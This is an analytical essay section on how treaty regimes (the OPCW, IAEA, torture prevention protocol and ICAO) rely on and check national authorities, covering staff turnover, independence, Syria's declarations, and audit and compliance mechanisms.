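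The OPCW's Mentorship/Partnership Programme pairs an experienced National Authority with one that needs support. The two visit each other, and the mentor shares what it has learned about drafting laws, running the office, handling inspections and controlling trade in scheduled chemicals. In the year to July 2025 the programme paired India with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala, and ten countries discussed five new partnerships.

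The OPCW expects "noticeable advancements" from the exchanges but has not yet reported any results. Its yearly count of national legislation would include a new act in Kenya, which had only a draft law in 2025, or in Guatemala, which had partial legislation. But the count would not reflect any improvement in how Sri Lanka's office works, since Sri Lanka's legislation already covered all the initial measures.

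The IAEA's equivalent is the COMPASS programme, which it set up in 2020 because many states needed longer and more tailored help than its training courses could provide. According to the IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle*, some authorities lacked the legal powers or the tools to oversee their accounting systems.

Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan took part in the pilot, which ran from September 2020 to March 2023. The IAEA reports that the assistance led to new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven states and improved their technical capabilities. A Malaysian official, in a quotation the agency chose for its *COMPASS* page, called the assistance a "game changer" that in two years had helped her country review its regulations, write technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improve staff training. Saudi Arabia is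 now also one of the nine countries paying for the next cycle.

That cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. An expert mission first identifies what each country needs. The IAEA and national officials then agree on a work plan with a timetable and performance indicators, and the agency looks for up to three partner countries with suitable experience. These steps take time, and eight of the 16 activities in the first year were launch events and bilateral meetings. Three were workshops. Only two were in-person training, both in Bangladesh, one for the national regulator and the other a mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant. Bolivia's expert mission did not finish until March 2025, more than a third of the way through the cycle.

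Careful preparation probably makes the help more useful, but it limits how many countries can receive it. At four states per three-year cycle, COMPASS would need 75 years to reach a hundred states, so most authorities will continue to rely on ordinary courses and advice. COMPASS is also funded mainly by voluntary contributions, and the IAEA says the programme needs more of them to be sustainable. The agency tracks progress internally every quarter and plans a longer-term evaluation of the effect on national accounting systems. Until it publishes that evaluation, the reported results list what governments adopted, without evidence that their accounts became more accurate.

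### When officials leave

Training an official is of limited use if that person moves to another post six months later, a problem the OPCW has run into repeatedly. In 2025 some governments reported having less legislation in place than they had reported in earlier years, and some of them corrected their answers when OPCW staff asked about the differences. The OPCW attributes the discrepancies partly to inadequate national systems for keeping knowledge. Presumably, new officials had filled in the form without knowing what their predecessors had established.

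Some National Authorities also say they don't fully know their own country's laws on the subject, often because other ministries don't tell them about changes. In several countries, frequent staff changes and poor records have slowed the follow-up needed to get a law adopted. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned earlier drafts and are starting again. Whatever the reasons, the next drafters will work faster if they have a file explaining why the last attempt failed.

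Nuclear offices have the same weakness. Across the five states in the IAEA's survey, seven of the 17 staff had less than two years' experience of safeguards. The offices in States 1, 2 and 4 had the newest staff, and nobody in State 1's office had more than five years' experience. Some of these newcomers may have filled new posts, which would be good news, but they still needed somebody to teach them. In State 3, by contrast, two of the three staff had between 20 and 30 years' experience, so the office could lose most of its knowledge if both retired.

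Losing records can create more work for an authority than losing staff. One country in the IAEA's guide had many old, unused neutron sources containing plutonium but was missing the original documents. The safeguards authority had to ask its technical support organisation, a body of outside specialists, to develop a way to measure the plutonium in them. A properly kept register would have avoided much of that work.

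The OPCW's main remedy is to keep a copy of the records itself. Since 2020 governments have been able to submit updates through an online platform, where officials can look up their country's earlier answers. About 40% of submissions came this way in 2025, up from 38% in 2024, and the OPCW finds that inconsistencies are now easier to spot. The platform is probably most useful to very small authorities, because a new official can learn the country's position without having to find their predecessor. It doesn't record the reasoning behind the answers, and most governments that reply still don't use it.

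Deputies are another remedy if they get some practice. All five countries in the survey had between one and six people outside the core team who could help with safeguards. State 2 used its three for nearly a third of inspections, so they would know what to do if a colleague resigned. State 4 called on its three only about once a year, for workshops, so they would have much more to learn. A country that can't spare officials as deputies can hire outside help. One authority contracted its technical support organisation to join national inspections whenever its own inspectors were unavailable.

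Written procedures help a new official take over. Two of the three workshops that COMPASS held in 2024 were consultations with Ghana on writing such procedures. Another country, while preparing to give up its small quantities protocol, drew up agreements between its safeguards authority and the foreign ministry, customs and the universities. The agreements set out who would write to the IAEA, how inspection equipment would clear customs, and how universities would declare relevant research. Such arrangements often depend on two officials knowing each other, and a signed agreement is more likely to last when one of them leaves.

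A government can also try to keep staff longer. One regulator offers to pay for new recruits' graduate degrees if they agree to stay for twice as long as the degree takes. The IAEA also mentions that a state preparing for its first nuclear facility can hire experts from abroad, including recent retirees from other countries' authorities, though it advises passing their expertise on to permanent staff. Neither measure would help much in a foreign ministry, which moves its staff regularly as a matter of policy, so a national office there needs files that a newcomer can use.

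## Independence from operators and from government

An office with experienced staff and complete files can still send a false report if the person who signs it answers to somebody who wants it false. Several treaties try to prevent this by asking for "independence", which can mean separation from operators, promoters or the government. An office is independent of operators if the people who check a plant's figures do not work for the plant. It is independent of promoters if its budget and director do not depend on a ministry whose job is to help the industry grow. It is independent of the government if ministers cannot tell it what to report or dismiss its head for what it reports.

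A state can provide one kind of independence without the others. For example, a safety inspectorate inside an energy ministry may be strict with the power company while its minister campaigns for more power stations.

The importance of each kind of independence depends on who might cheat. *Overview of IAEA Guidelines for State Systems of Accounting* (Buechler, 1983), a lecture for a training course on national accounting systems, listed plant operators, individuals or groups, and states as the possible diverters of nuclear material. Separation from operators helps a national office catch a dishonest plant. If the state itself is diverting the material, only an office independent of the government could report it. Of the four treaty texts below, only the last requires such an office.

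| Instrument | From operators | From promoters | From the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VII(4) | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| IAEA model safeguards agreement, para. 81 | Affects how much the IAEA inspects | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Art. 8 | Required | Required | Not required |
| Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, Arts 17–18 | Required | Required in effect | Required |

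### Paragraph 81 and the amount of inspection

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits routine inspection of each plant. Under paragraph 80, the ceiling for a reactor is one-sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 inspector-days at 300 days to the year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the ceiling is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, with a minimum of 450, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput in kilograms. The hypothetical fuel plant in the earlier plutonium balance, which sends out about 300 kg a year, would have a ceiling of 30 × √300, or about 520 inspector-days.

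Paragraph 81 then lists the criteria for deciding how much of that allowance the IAEA should use. They cover the form of the nuclear material, the effectiveness of the state's accounting system, the country's fuel cycle, its nuclear links with other states, and technical progress in safeguards. To judge the accounting system's effectiveness, the IAEA considers how far operators are "functionally independent of the State's accounting and control system", whether the state has carried out the measures in paragraph 32, how promptly it reports, whether its reports agree with the IAEA's own findings, and how much material is unaccounted for.

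When an office independent of the plant checks its measurements, the IAEA has a second check on them and can do less of the work itself. If plant staff also keep the state's accounts, the state's report repeats the plant's own figures, and an inspector learns almost nothing by comparing the two.

The paragraph gives no weights, so nobody outside the IAEA can say how many of the 520 days an independent office would save. It also offers little to a country with very little material, since a plant with no more than five effective kilograms (a measure that adjusts uranium's weight for its enrichment) faces at most one routine inspection a year anyway. The incentive is strongest for countries with large plants, which can also best afford a separate office.

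The IAEA now plans its work for each country as a whole as well as plant by plant. In its 2016 guidance for states, the IAEA calls the effectiveness of the national system an important factor in that planning, but it does not use such factors to grade countries. A state whose operators keep its accounts can therefore expect more visits, but it does not risk losing its membership.

### South Korea's accountants

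South Korea shows what can go wrong when the people keeping the nuclear material accounts work for the operator. In August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The IAEA's Director General reported to the Board that November that the lasers had produced about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. Scientists had also separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and made about 150 kg of natural uranium metal at undeclared sites.

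The Technology Center for Nuclear Control, which did the technical work on the national accounts, was then part of the same research institute. Its staff would have had to report colleagues to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which supervised the institute and also promoted nuclear research.

The government moved the work from the institute to a new National Nuclear Management and Control Agency in late 2004, and in 2006 gave it to a separate body, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it set up a Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, which now oversees that body. South Korea separated its accountants from the main operator within about two years, but from the ministry that promoted the industry only after seven years, and they are still not independent of the government.

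The old arrangement explains only part of the failure. The centre dates from 1994, so it could not have stopped the plutonium work. The 0.2 grams of enriched uranium would round to zero in accounts kept to the nearest gram. The 150 kg of uranium metal is more damaging, because it should have left a trace in somebody's records. A separate office would have had more reason to look for it, but might not have found it. The experiments came to light after the additional protocol took effect for South Korea in February 2004, because the government then had to describe nuclear research it had not had to report before, and its officials had to question the institute.

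The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. By 2008 the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The reorganisation and the additional protocol both came before that conclusion, so it can't be used to measure how much the new office contributed.

### Separating regulators from promoters

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which has applied to civil nuclear power plants since 1996, sets stricter requirements for the national office than the safeguards agreement does. Article 8 requires each party to establish or designate a regulatory body with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources", and to take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

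The United States had made a similar change in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation. Under the NRC's material accounting rules, a plant must promptly notify the agency if its accounts suggest a loss or theft, and it faces penalties for breaking the rules.

Article 8 does not define "effective" separation. A regulator can be in the same government as the promoter, and even in the same ministry if the government can persuade others that the two jobs are separate. The IAEA safety guide *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* has more detailed recommendations on how a regulator should organise itself to work independently, but governments do not have to follow it.

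Japan was a party to the Convention from the start, but its nuclear safety agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the regulators had been too close to the operator and to the industry's supporters in government. Japan replaced the agency with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. For about 15 years, Japan had been bound by the clause while keeping the arrangement it was meant to prevent. The clause may have helped in other countries, but it is evidently not enough by itself to make a government give up control of its regulator.

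### Bodies that inspect the government

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, adopted in 2002, requires every party to have an independent "national preventive mechanism", a body that visits prisons, police cells, psychiatric hospitals and other places of detention. Governments run most of these places, so a body that was independent of prison governors but took orders from the justice minister would be of little use.

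The Protocol therefore sets out conditions in some detail:

- Article 18 requires the state to guarantee the body's functional independence and that of its staff, and to provide the resources it needs.
- Article 19 gives the body at least the power to examine regularly how detainees are treated, to make recommendations, and to comment on laws and bills.
- Article 20 entitles it to information about every place of detention, access to all of them, private interviews with people of its choice, and direct contact with the UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which oversees the system.
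- Article 21 forbids reprisals against anyone who gives it information.

None of the offices described earlier has all of this. The right to contact the Subcommittee directly is especially unusual, because it lets the body write to Geneva without going through the foreign ministry. A National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Convention also writes to its treaty body, but on the government's behalf.

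A state must designate its mechanism within a year of ratification, according to *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*, a UN press release carried by Scoop. Article 24 lets a state postpone this for up to three years and then ask for two more. The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture keeps a public list of parties that are substantially overdue. In 2016 the list had 11 states that were more than three years late. It had 14 by the end of 2020 and 15 in early 2024, nine of them in Africa, according to a United Nations meeting record. The Protocol had 93 parties in early 2024, so about one in six was substantially overdue. The total number of late states was probably higher, since the list leaves out those that have only recently missed the deadline.

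I've found no later count, but the list is probably shorter now. UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026) reports that Australia, Benin, Madagascar, Nigeria and South Africa had new mechanisms in 2025. Benin and Nigeria were on the 2016 list, so each was more than twelve years late. The Subcommittee's vice-chair, Elīna Šteinerte, said that many other parties were making no effort to create a mechanism. In a report from about 2019, the Subcommittee found "little sense of urgency" in the late states, even in some that it had visited twice.

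Lack of money is one reason for delay but does not seem to be the main one. A UN fund awarded $316,545 to 11 projects in 2024, an average of about $29,000 each, according to the *Eighteenth annual report of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture* (2025). Gabon and Liberia, both on the 2016 list, received grants toward their overdue mechanisms. In May 2026 the UN Committee against Torture was still urging Gabon to make its mechanism operational, in particular by amending its legislation, according to UN Geneva (2026). Gabon's parliament could pass such an amendment without much money.

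A state can also leave the overdue list while its mechanism is still weak. To leave, it has to notify the Subcommittee of the official designation and send documents that provide for the mechanism's establishment and effective functioning. The government may not do everything those documents provide for, and UN Geneva (2025) reports that the Subcommittee, after its 2024 visits, wanted some existing mechanisms to become significantly stronger and more independent.

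By contrast, nearly every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a National Authority. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the torture protocol, which has far less staff behind it than the OPCW and threatens governments more directly. But it suggests that fewer states comply when a treaty requires more of them. A foreign minister can name a chemical weapons office in one letter, whereas an independent prison inspectorate usually needs a law, a budget and a government willing to let outsiders interview its prisoners.

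### Syria's two National Authorities

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than a thousand people. It named a National Authority, as Article VII(4) requires, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which were later all destroyed under international supervision. But the declaration left out a good deal. By September 2021 Syria had amended it 17 times and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

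In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites connected with three attacks in March 2017, and to settle the open issues. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended several of its rights. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), which covers the period to late May 2026, states that after more than 12 years Syria's declaration still could not "be considered as accurate and complete".

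At least some people in or around the old National Authority knew more than the declarations contained, so incompetence alone does not explain the omissions. OPCW staff interviewed chemical weapons experts who had worked for the Authority, but only after the Assad government, which had wanted the omissions kept secret, fell in December 2024. In August 2025 these experts told them about undeclared containers and 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

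Syria's new foreign minister informed the OPCW of a new National Authority on 26 October 2025. In January 2026 the Authority handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents, and the OPCW received three more boxes, with over 7,500 pages, in March. By October the foreign minister said Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In November Syria's emergencies minister told the OPCW's annual conference that the figure was more than 100,000 pages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, which fits the OPCW's earlier page counts better.

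In May 2026 OPCW inspectors, working with the new authorities, found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration. The foreign minister said his government had taken the initiative, while Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* attributes the change to the inspectors' discoveries. Both accounts may be partly true, since the inspectors needed the government's help to reach the sites. Syria regained its suspended rights on 9 July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

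Russia, an ally of the former government, disputes parts of this account. In September 2026 its UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising its investigation and said that Russia had "reasonable doubts" about findings attributed to the former government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The new government has a motive to make its predecessor look bad, but the evidence does not depend on its word. Laboratories designated by the OPCW found chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels, and inspectors saw the munitions for themselves.

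The improvement came mainly from the change of government and had little to do with the legal form of the office. OPCW teams returned to Syria in March 2025, seven months before the foreign minister announced the new authority, and the experts had already described the cylinders in August. Under Assad, an independent National Authority would have been independent only on paper, because the army held the weapons and officials had good reason to fear reporting it.

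The new authority wanted to cooperate and had a cooperative government behind it, but the cylinders left the base without its permission. The OPCW had advised it to keep them there until inspectors could visit. When the inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the authority's officials told them that the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where. The next day the Syrian authorities explained that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors later saw parts that might have come from them. The army opened an investigation.

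### What the statistics show

*What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), by Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram, is the best-known statistical study of such safeguards. National human rights institutions are public bodies that promote and monitor human rights, and many also serve as the torture protocol's mechanisms. Linos and Pegram compared the design of these institutions with their effectiveness and found that formal safeguards, such as a secure legal basis, made a large contribution to effectiveness, even in authoritarian states and states in transition to democracy. The power to handle individual complaints was particularly valuable because, they argued, it helps an institution build public support.

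This is encouraging for treaty drafters, since wording is what they control. But governments choose the design of their own institutions, and a government that grants strong safeguards may already be more willing to listen. The effect also appears in authoritarian states, which weakens this objection but does not remove it, because authoritarian governments also differ in how much criticism they tolerate. Effectiveness is also hard to measure for a body that mainly gives advice. Popular support would probably help a National Authority less than a human rights institution, because a National Authority mostly sends confidential figures to The Hague, while a human rights institution addresses the public.

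*Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), by Richard Carver and Lisa Handley, studied the incidence of torture in 16 countries over about thirty years. Better practice in detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer, had the strongest association with less torture, followed by prosecution of torturers. Independent monitoring of places of detention had a smaller effect, and complaints bodies had no measurable effect. This need not contradict Linos and Pegram, because taking complaints may make an institution stronger and better known without making the police less violent. But it means that an institution's strength is not good evidence of its results.

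The longer record of central banks differs between industrial and developing countries. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied up to 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the frequency with which governors were replaced predicted inflation, but legal independence did not. Adam Posen, an American economist, has argued that the link in industrial countries may have another cause, since a financial industry that dislikes inflation can win both an independent bank and low inflation.

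None of these studies covers treaty offices. If the central bank result carries over, an outsider would learn more about an office's independence by counting how many directors have lost their jobs after an awkward report than by reading the statute, at least in countries where governments often ignore their own laws.

### Access and cost

Independence can also make an office less useful. An official inside the foreign ministry sees the cables, knows which minister to call, and can get a reply from customs by invoking the ministry's name, while a separate agency may learn of a decision from the newspapers. An outside commission would probably have less influence over India's defence ministry than the National Authority in the Cabinet Secretariat has. The health contacts surveyed in 2019 had trouble with uncooperative ministries, and moving the contacts out of government would hardly have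 helped.

Closeness to ministers is no guarantee either, as the missing cylinders in Syria showed. Passing messages and coordinating ministries require access to government, while checking an operator's figures requires independence from the operator. A government could leave the correspondence with the foreign ministry and give the checking to another body, but this works only if the two communicate.

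For a small state, the harder objection to an independent agency is cost. One of the five safeguards offices in the IAEA's survey had 0.4 of a full-time post. An independent agency of that size would need its own director, auditor and premises, and would spend more on these than on accounting for uranium. Many countries give the torture protocol's work to an existing human rights institution for the same reason. Šteinerte warned in 2026 that the broad mandates of many such institutions made it difficult for them to do the preventive work as well.

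A cheaper arrangement is to use an official from outside the operator without creating a new agency. If the country's only reactor belongs to a university, a radiation inspector from the health ministry can check its nuclear material accounts, with a right to see the records and to write to the IAEA. This gives independence from the operator at almost no cost, but no protection from a minister who wants the figures changed.

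Neighbouring states can also share an office. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency that keeps accounts of nuclear material in both countries, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An inspector who works for the other government has little reason to hide a loss of material. However, the two countries had large nuclear programmes and a rivalry that gave each a reason to watch the other. Small states with a few hospital sources each would need a different reason to pay for a shared office.

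## How treaty bodies check that an authority works

Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check each other's nuclear plants, so inspectors from one country could catch a false figure in the other's accounts. Most national authorities have no such arrangement, and their only outside check comes from the treaty body. Treaty bodies know far more about factories and nuclear material than about the government offices that report on them. OPCW inspectors can go through a chemical plant's stock records, but the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for no routine inspection of the National Authority itself.

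### A yearly questionnaire

The OPCW relies mostly on what governments report about themselves. In March 2025 it asked every member for an update in two tables, one on the laws that every member needs and one on the extra laws for countries with declarable chemical industry. OPCW staff review the answers and record each state as having laws that cover all the initial measures, laws that cover some of them, or no law. The Executive Council considers the results and passes them to the yearly conference of all members. Between Council meetings, a diplomat from one of the member states, known as a facilitator, consults the others about Article VII. Sandra Rodríguez of Peru reported to the Council as facilitator in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

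When a state doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves its entry unchanged, so the totals mix new information with old. The 136 replies in 2025 were the second-highest number since the present criteria took effect, but in 2014 and 2015 only 53 states replied, so nearly three-quarters of the entries in those years must have been based on older information.

Kiribati and Niue are not the only states with very old entries. At least ten of the 130 states that the OPCW counts as having complete laws last updated their information in 2019 or earlier, including the Central African Republic (2014) and the Cook Islands (2015). The OPCW table lists Equatorial Guinea as having a draft law "under development and consideration", based on information from 2007.

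The OPCW can check some answers against the laws themselves, because 159 states have sent it the text of some or all of their measures. Since 166 states report having a law, at least seven have reported one without sending any text. Even a complete text shows only that parliament passed the law. The OPCW's yearly overview counts legal provisions and has no figures on budgets, national inspections or prosecutions, so an authority that regularly enforces its law can have the same entry as one that never has.

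### The seven measures, counted

Some of the seven initial measures contain several provisions, which the OPCW counts separately. For each measure, the table below gives the provision that most states reported having in full on 31 July 2025.

| Initial measure | Provision counted | States, out of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| National Authority | The state has named one | 192 |
| Prohibitions | A ban on chemical weapons | 153 |
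| Penalties | Punishment for breaking that ban | 150 |
| Definitions | "Chemical weapons", as the Convention defines them | 148 |
| Legal basis for regulations | A power to issue further rules | 142 |
| Control of scheduled chemicals | Reporting on transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals | 136 |
| Penal law for nationals abroad | Extension to citizens' acts anywhere | 132 |
| All seven | Laws covering every initial measure | 130 |

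The biggest drop is between the first measure and the second. Forty states do not report a full ban on chemical weapons in their own law. Assuming that Somalia, which has no authority and no legislation, is one of them, the other 39 have named an authority.

Sixty-three states lack complete laws. Of these, 36 have some of the required provisions and 27 have reported none. Somalia, the only state that had not named an authority, is among the 27. The remaining 62 National Authorities, nearly a third of the total, therefore work without the full set of laws, and 26 of them work with no reported law.

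Replies to the questionnaire are a crude test of whether a National Authority provides the "effective liaison" that Article VII(4) requires. In 2025, 57 states did not reply, and all of them except Somalia had a National Authority. That means 56 of the 192 authorities (29%) did not reply, although Luxembourg and Sao Tome and Principe updated their information by talking to OPCW staff. Seventeen of the 56 authorities were in states with no reported law.

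The OPCW also tracks national laws on access for inspectors and the protection of confidential information. By July 2025, 118 states reported laws giving inspectors full access to facilities, up from 95 in 2013, and another 12 reported partial provisions. On confidentiality, 127 states reported full provisions, up from 94, and nine reported partial ones. These are among the additional measures that the OPCW requires of states with declarable industry, so a country with no chemical plant is not necessarily in breach because it lacks them. Seventy-six states had factories or laboratories to declare for 2024, far fewer than the 118 with full access laws. But the OPCW notes that some states with declarable industry have yet to report on the additional measures, and a plant owner in one of those states might have no legal duty to let inspectors in.

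These numbers may not be comparable from year to year. The count of states with a law on the initial declarations for industrial sites fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Eighteen parliaments are unlikely to have repealed such a law, and the 2013 figure can't be a count of laws as the OPCW counts them now, because only 142 states had reported any implementing legislation that year. The OPCW has probably corrected its records or changed what it counts.

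Progress on the initial measures looks more solid, but part of it may also be better record-keeping. The number of states with complete laws rose from 128 to 130 in the year to July 2025, when the OPCW added the Philippines and Samoa. It did so after considering their latest answers and reviewing what it knew of their legal systems, and it doesn't mention a new act in either country.

### What one missing authority can't prove

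It is hard to tell whether naming an authority makes a government more likely to pass laws or send its declarations on time, because there are almost no states without one to compare. In July 2025, 192 states had an authority and one did not.

Somalia has no National Authority, but it also differs from most other members in many other ways, including decades of civil war. If its laws are worse than Kenya's or Panama's, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the lack of an authority. All 130 states with complete laws have an authority, but so does every state without complete laws except one, so these figures don't show whether having an authority helps states complete their laws.

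A comparison from an earlier period, when more states lacked an authority, would be better. A researcher could have recorded the year each government named its office and the year its parliament passed the law, and looked for a pattern. India, for example, named its authority eight years before its act took effect. But a government that takes the Convention seriously is likely to do both earlier than one that doesn't, so the study would tend to attribute to the office what the government's own interest had caused.

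A National Authority can plausibly help a state pass its implementing law. The OPCW describes the authority as crucial to this because it can prepare the draft, consult the ministries and get the bill onto the legislative agenda. Without one, nobody in the government may have that job. Still, 62 states with an authority lack complete laws. They include Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, Niger and Papua New Guinea, which have belonged to the Convention since it took effect in April 1997 and had no reported implementing legislation 28 years later.

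Governments would learn more from comparing well-run offices with badly run ones than from comparing countries that have an office with countries that don't. To judge how well the offices are run, someone has to visit and assess them.

### Missions that a state must ask for

Since 2004, the IAEA's safeguards advisory service, ISSAS, has sent teams of IAEA staff and outside experts to review countries' systems of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSACs). According to guidelines in IAEA (2021), any state with a safeguards agreement can ask for a mission, even if it has no significant nuclear activities.

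A request has to come from a suitable level of government, and the head of the IAEA's safeguards department must approve it. Preparation takes six to nine months. The government sends the team a file describing its system, and the two sides agree on the scope. The visit lasts three to seven working days.

At the state level, the team can review the legal framework, the accounts and reports, import and export controls, the information system, national inspections, and the recruitment and training of staff. At plants and other sites, it can review how operators keep their part of the accounts and whether IAEA inspectors can do their work. The team assesses how well these arrangements meet the state's safeguards obligations, so it can find problems that the OPCW's questionnaire would not reveal, such as an office that has the legal power to inspect but no trained inspector.

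The team sends its report and recommendations to the state, which can turn them into an action plan and ask for a follow-up mission. The guidelines stress that the mission is "not a safeguards inspection". This probably makes officials more open, since they can admit to a missing register without starting a compliance case. But it also means that other governments learn the result only if the state shares it, and that the state can ignore the advice.

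By October 2021 the IAEA had carried out 24 missions in 23 countries, so only one country had received a second. At that average pace of about 1.4 missions a year, the agency would need more than 130 years to visit the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2025. The states that most need a review may also be the least likely to request one, because planning a mission a year ahead requires an office that already handles its correspondence. Governments preparing to build a reactor have a better reason to request one. The missions are useful to willing states, but nobody can use them to estimate how many of the world's SSACs work.

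### Aviation's compulsory audits

Civil aviation has gone further by making audits compulsory. In 1999 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the world's flight safety standards, began auditing how well its members oversee their own airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its members had voted to require the audits after a voluntary programme that started a few years earlier. By 2004, when the first round ended, ICAO had audited about 180 states, nearly its whole membership. By comparison, the IAEA's voluntary service visited 23 countries in seventeen years.

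ICAO's auditors assess eight "critical elements" of a national oversight system: basic legislation, detailed regulations, the organisation of the authority, qualified technical staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance of the industry, and the resolution of safety problems. They go through several hundred standard questions, look at documents and talk to officials, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. A state's score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

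score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Because each element has its own score, an auditor can distinguish a country with poor laws from one with good laws and nobody to apply them. Imagine a small state whose parliament has copied a model aviation act but whose authority has lost most of its inspectors to the airlines:

| Element | Applicable questions | Satisfactory | Score |
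|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Organisation | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Qualified staff | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| The three together | 60 | 38 | 63% |

The combined score of 63% makes the whole system look mediocre, while the separate scores point to a specific problem that a donor could help solve. An equivalent chemical weapons office could have full marks in the OPCW's tables, since it would have the law and the named authority. ICAO's global averages have usually been lower for qualified staff than for legislation, which suggests that many real countries have a problem similar to the imaginary country's.

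An audit can still miss problems. An authority may prepare its files for the auditors' visit and neglect them afterwards, a problem ICAO has tried to reduce by monitoring states continuously between audits. A satisfactory answer is also better evidence that a procedure exists than that inspectors follow it on a busy day. Sending trained auditors to so many countries is expensive, but governments accept the cost because the benefits are easy to see. A badly overseen airline can crash in another country with that country's citizens on board.

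In a January 2015 audit of Thailand, ICAO found serious weaknesses in how the country's aviation department certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and in June ICAO put a red flag beside Thailand's name on its public website. In December the United States downgraded Thailand in its own rating system, which kept Thai airlines from opening new routes there. By then the Thai government had broken up the department and created a new regulator. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, but the United States did not restore its top rating until April 2025. Thailand had an aviation authority throughout, so it would have passed a check limited to whether it had named one.

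### What happens to a state that fails

The pressure on Thailand came from other governments, and ICAO did not suspend it. The Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, allows governments to act on their own. Article 33 requires a country to recognise another's certificates for aircraft and crews only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Other governments can refuse an airline whose regulator they do not trust, and for this reason the European Union bans all airlines licensed by certain states.

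Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Executive Council asks a state to correct a compliance problem within a set time and the state does not, the conference of all members may restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges until it does. Failing to name a National Authority breaches Article VII(4), so the members could legally use this procedure against Somalia, though they have shown no sign of wanting to.

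In practice, a state that falls short of Article VII gets reminders and offers of help. When Somalia joined in 2013, the OPCW announced that it would be eligible for help drafting its legislation (*Somalia Joins Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2013). Twelve years later the OPCW was still helping Somalia with the simpler task of choosing an office to act as its national authority. The other 62 states without complete laws can ask the OPCW to comment on their drafts, and it reviewed legislation for six states in the year to July 2025. In April 2025 it held a conference where representatives of 23 African states used role play to practise arguing for a chemical weapons law. In July it invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague to discuss their bill.

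These efforts depend on the OPCW's funding, which has become less certain. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) that members had not paid about €20 million of their 2026 contributions, roughly a quarter of the budget, and that the Director-General had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December. The shortfall leaves the OPCW poorly placed to follow up with 63 governments about their own work.

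Unpaid dues are also one of the few failures with an automatic penalty. Under Article VIII, a state that owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years loses its vote in the OPCW, unless the conference accepts that the arrears were beyond its control. A state does not lose its vote for failing to name a National Authority.

No state appears to have lost membership rights for lacking an authority. Syria, the only member whose rights the OPCW has suspended under Article XII, had a National Authority throughout, and the members suspended its rights because of chemical weapons. They were also flexible about the conditions for lifting the suspension. According to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), the 2021 suspension decision required the Director-General to confirm that Syria had completed every measure asked of it, but 19 of 26 issues were still open ten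 days before the members restored its rights in July 2026.

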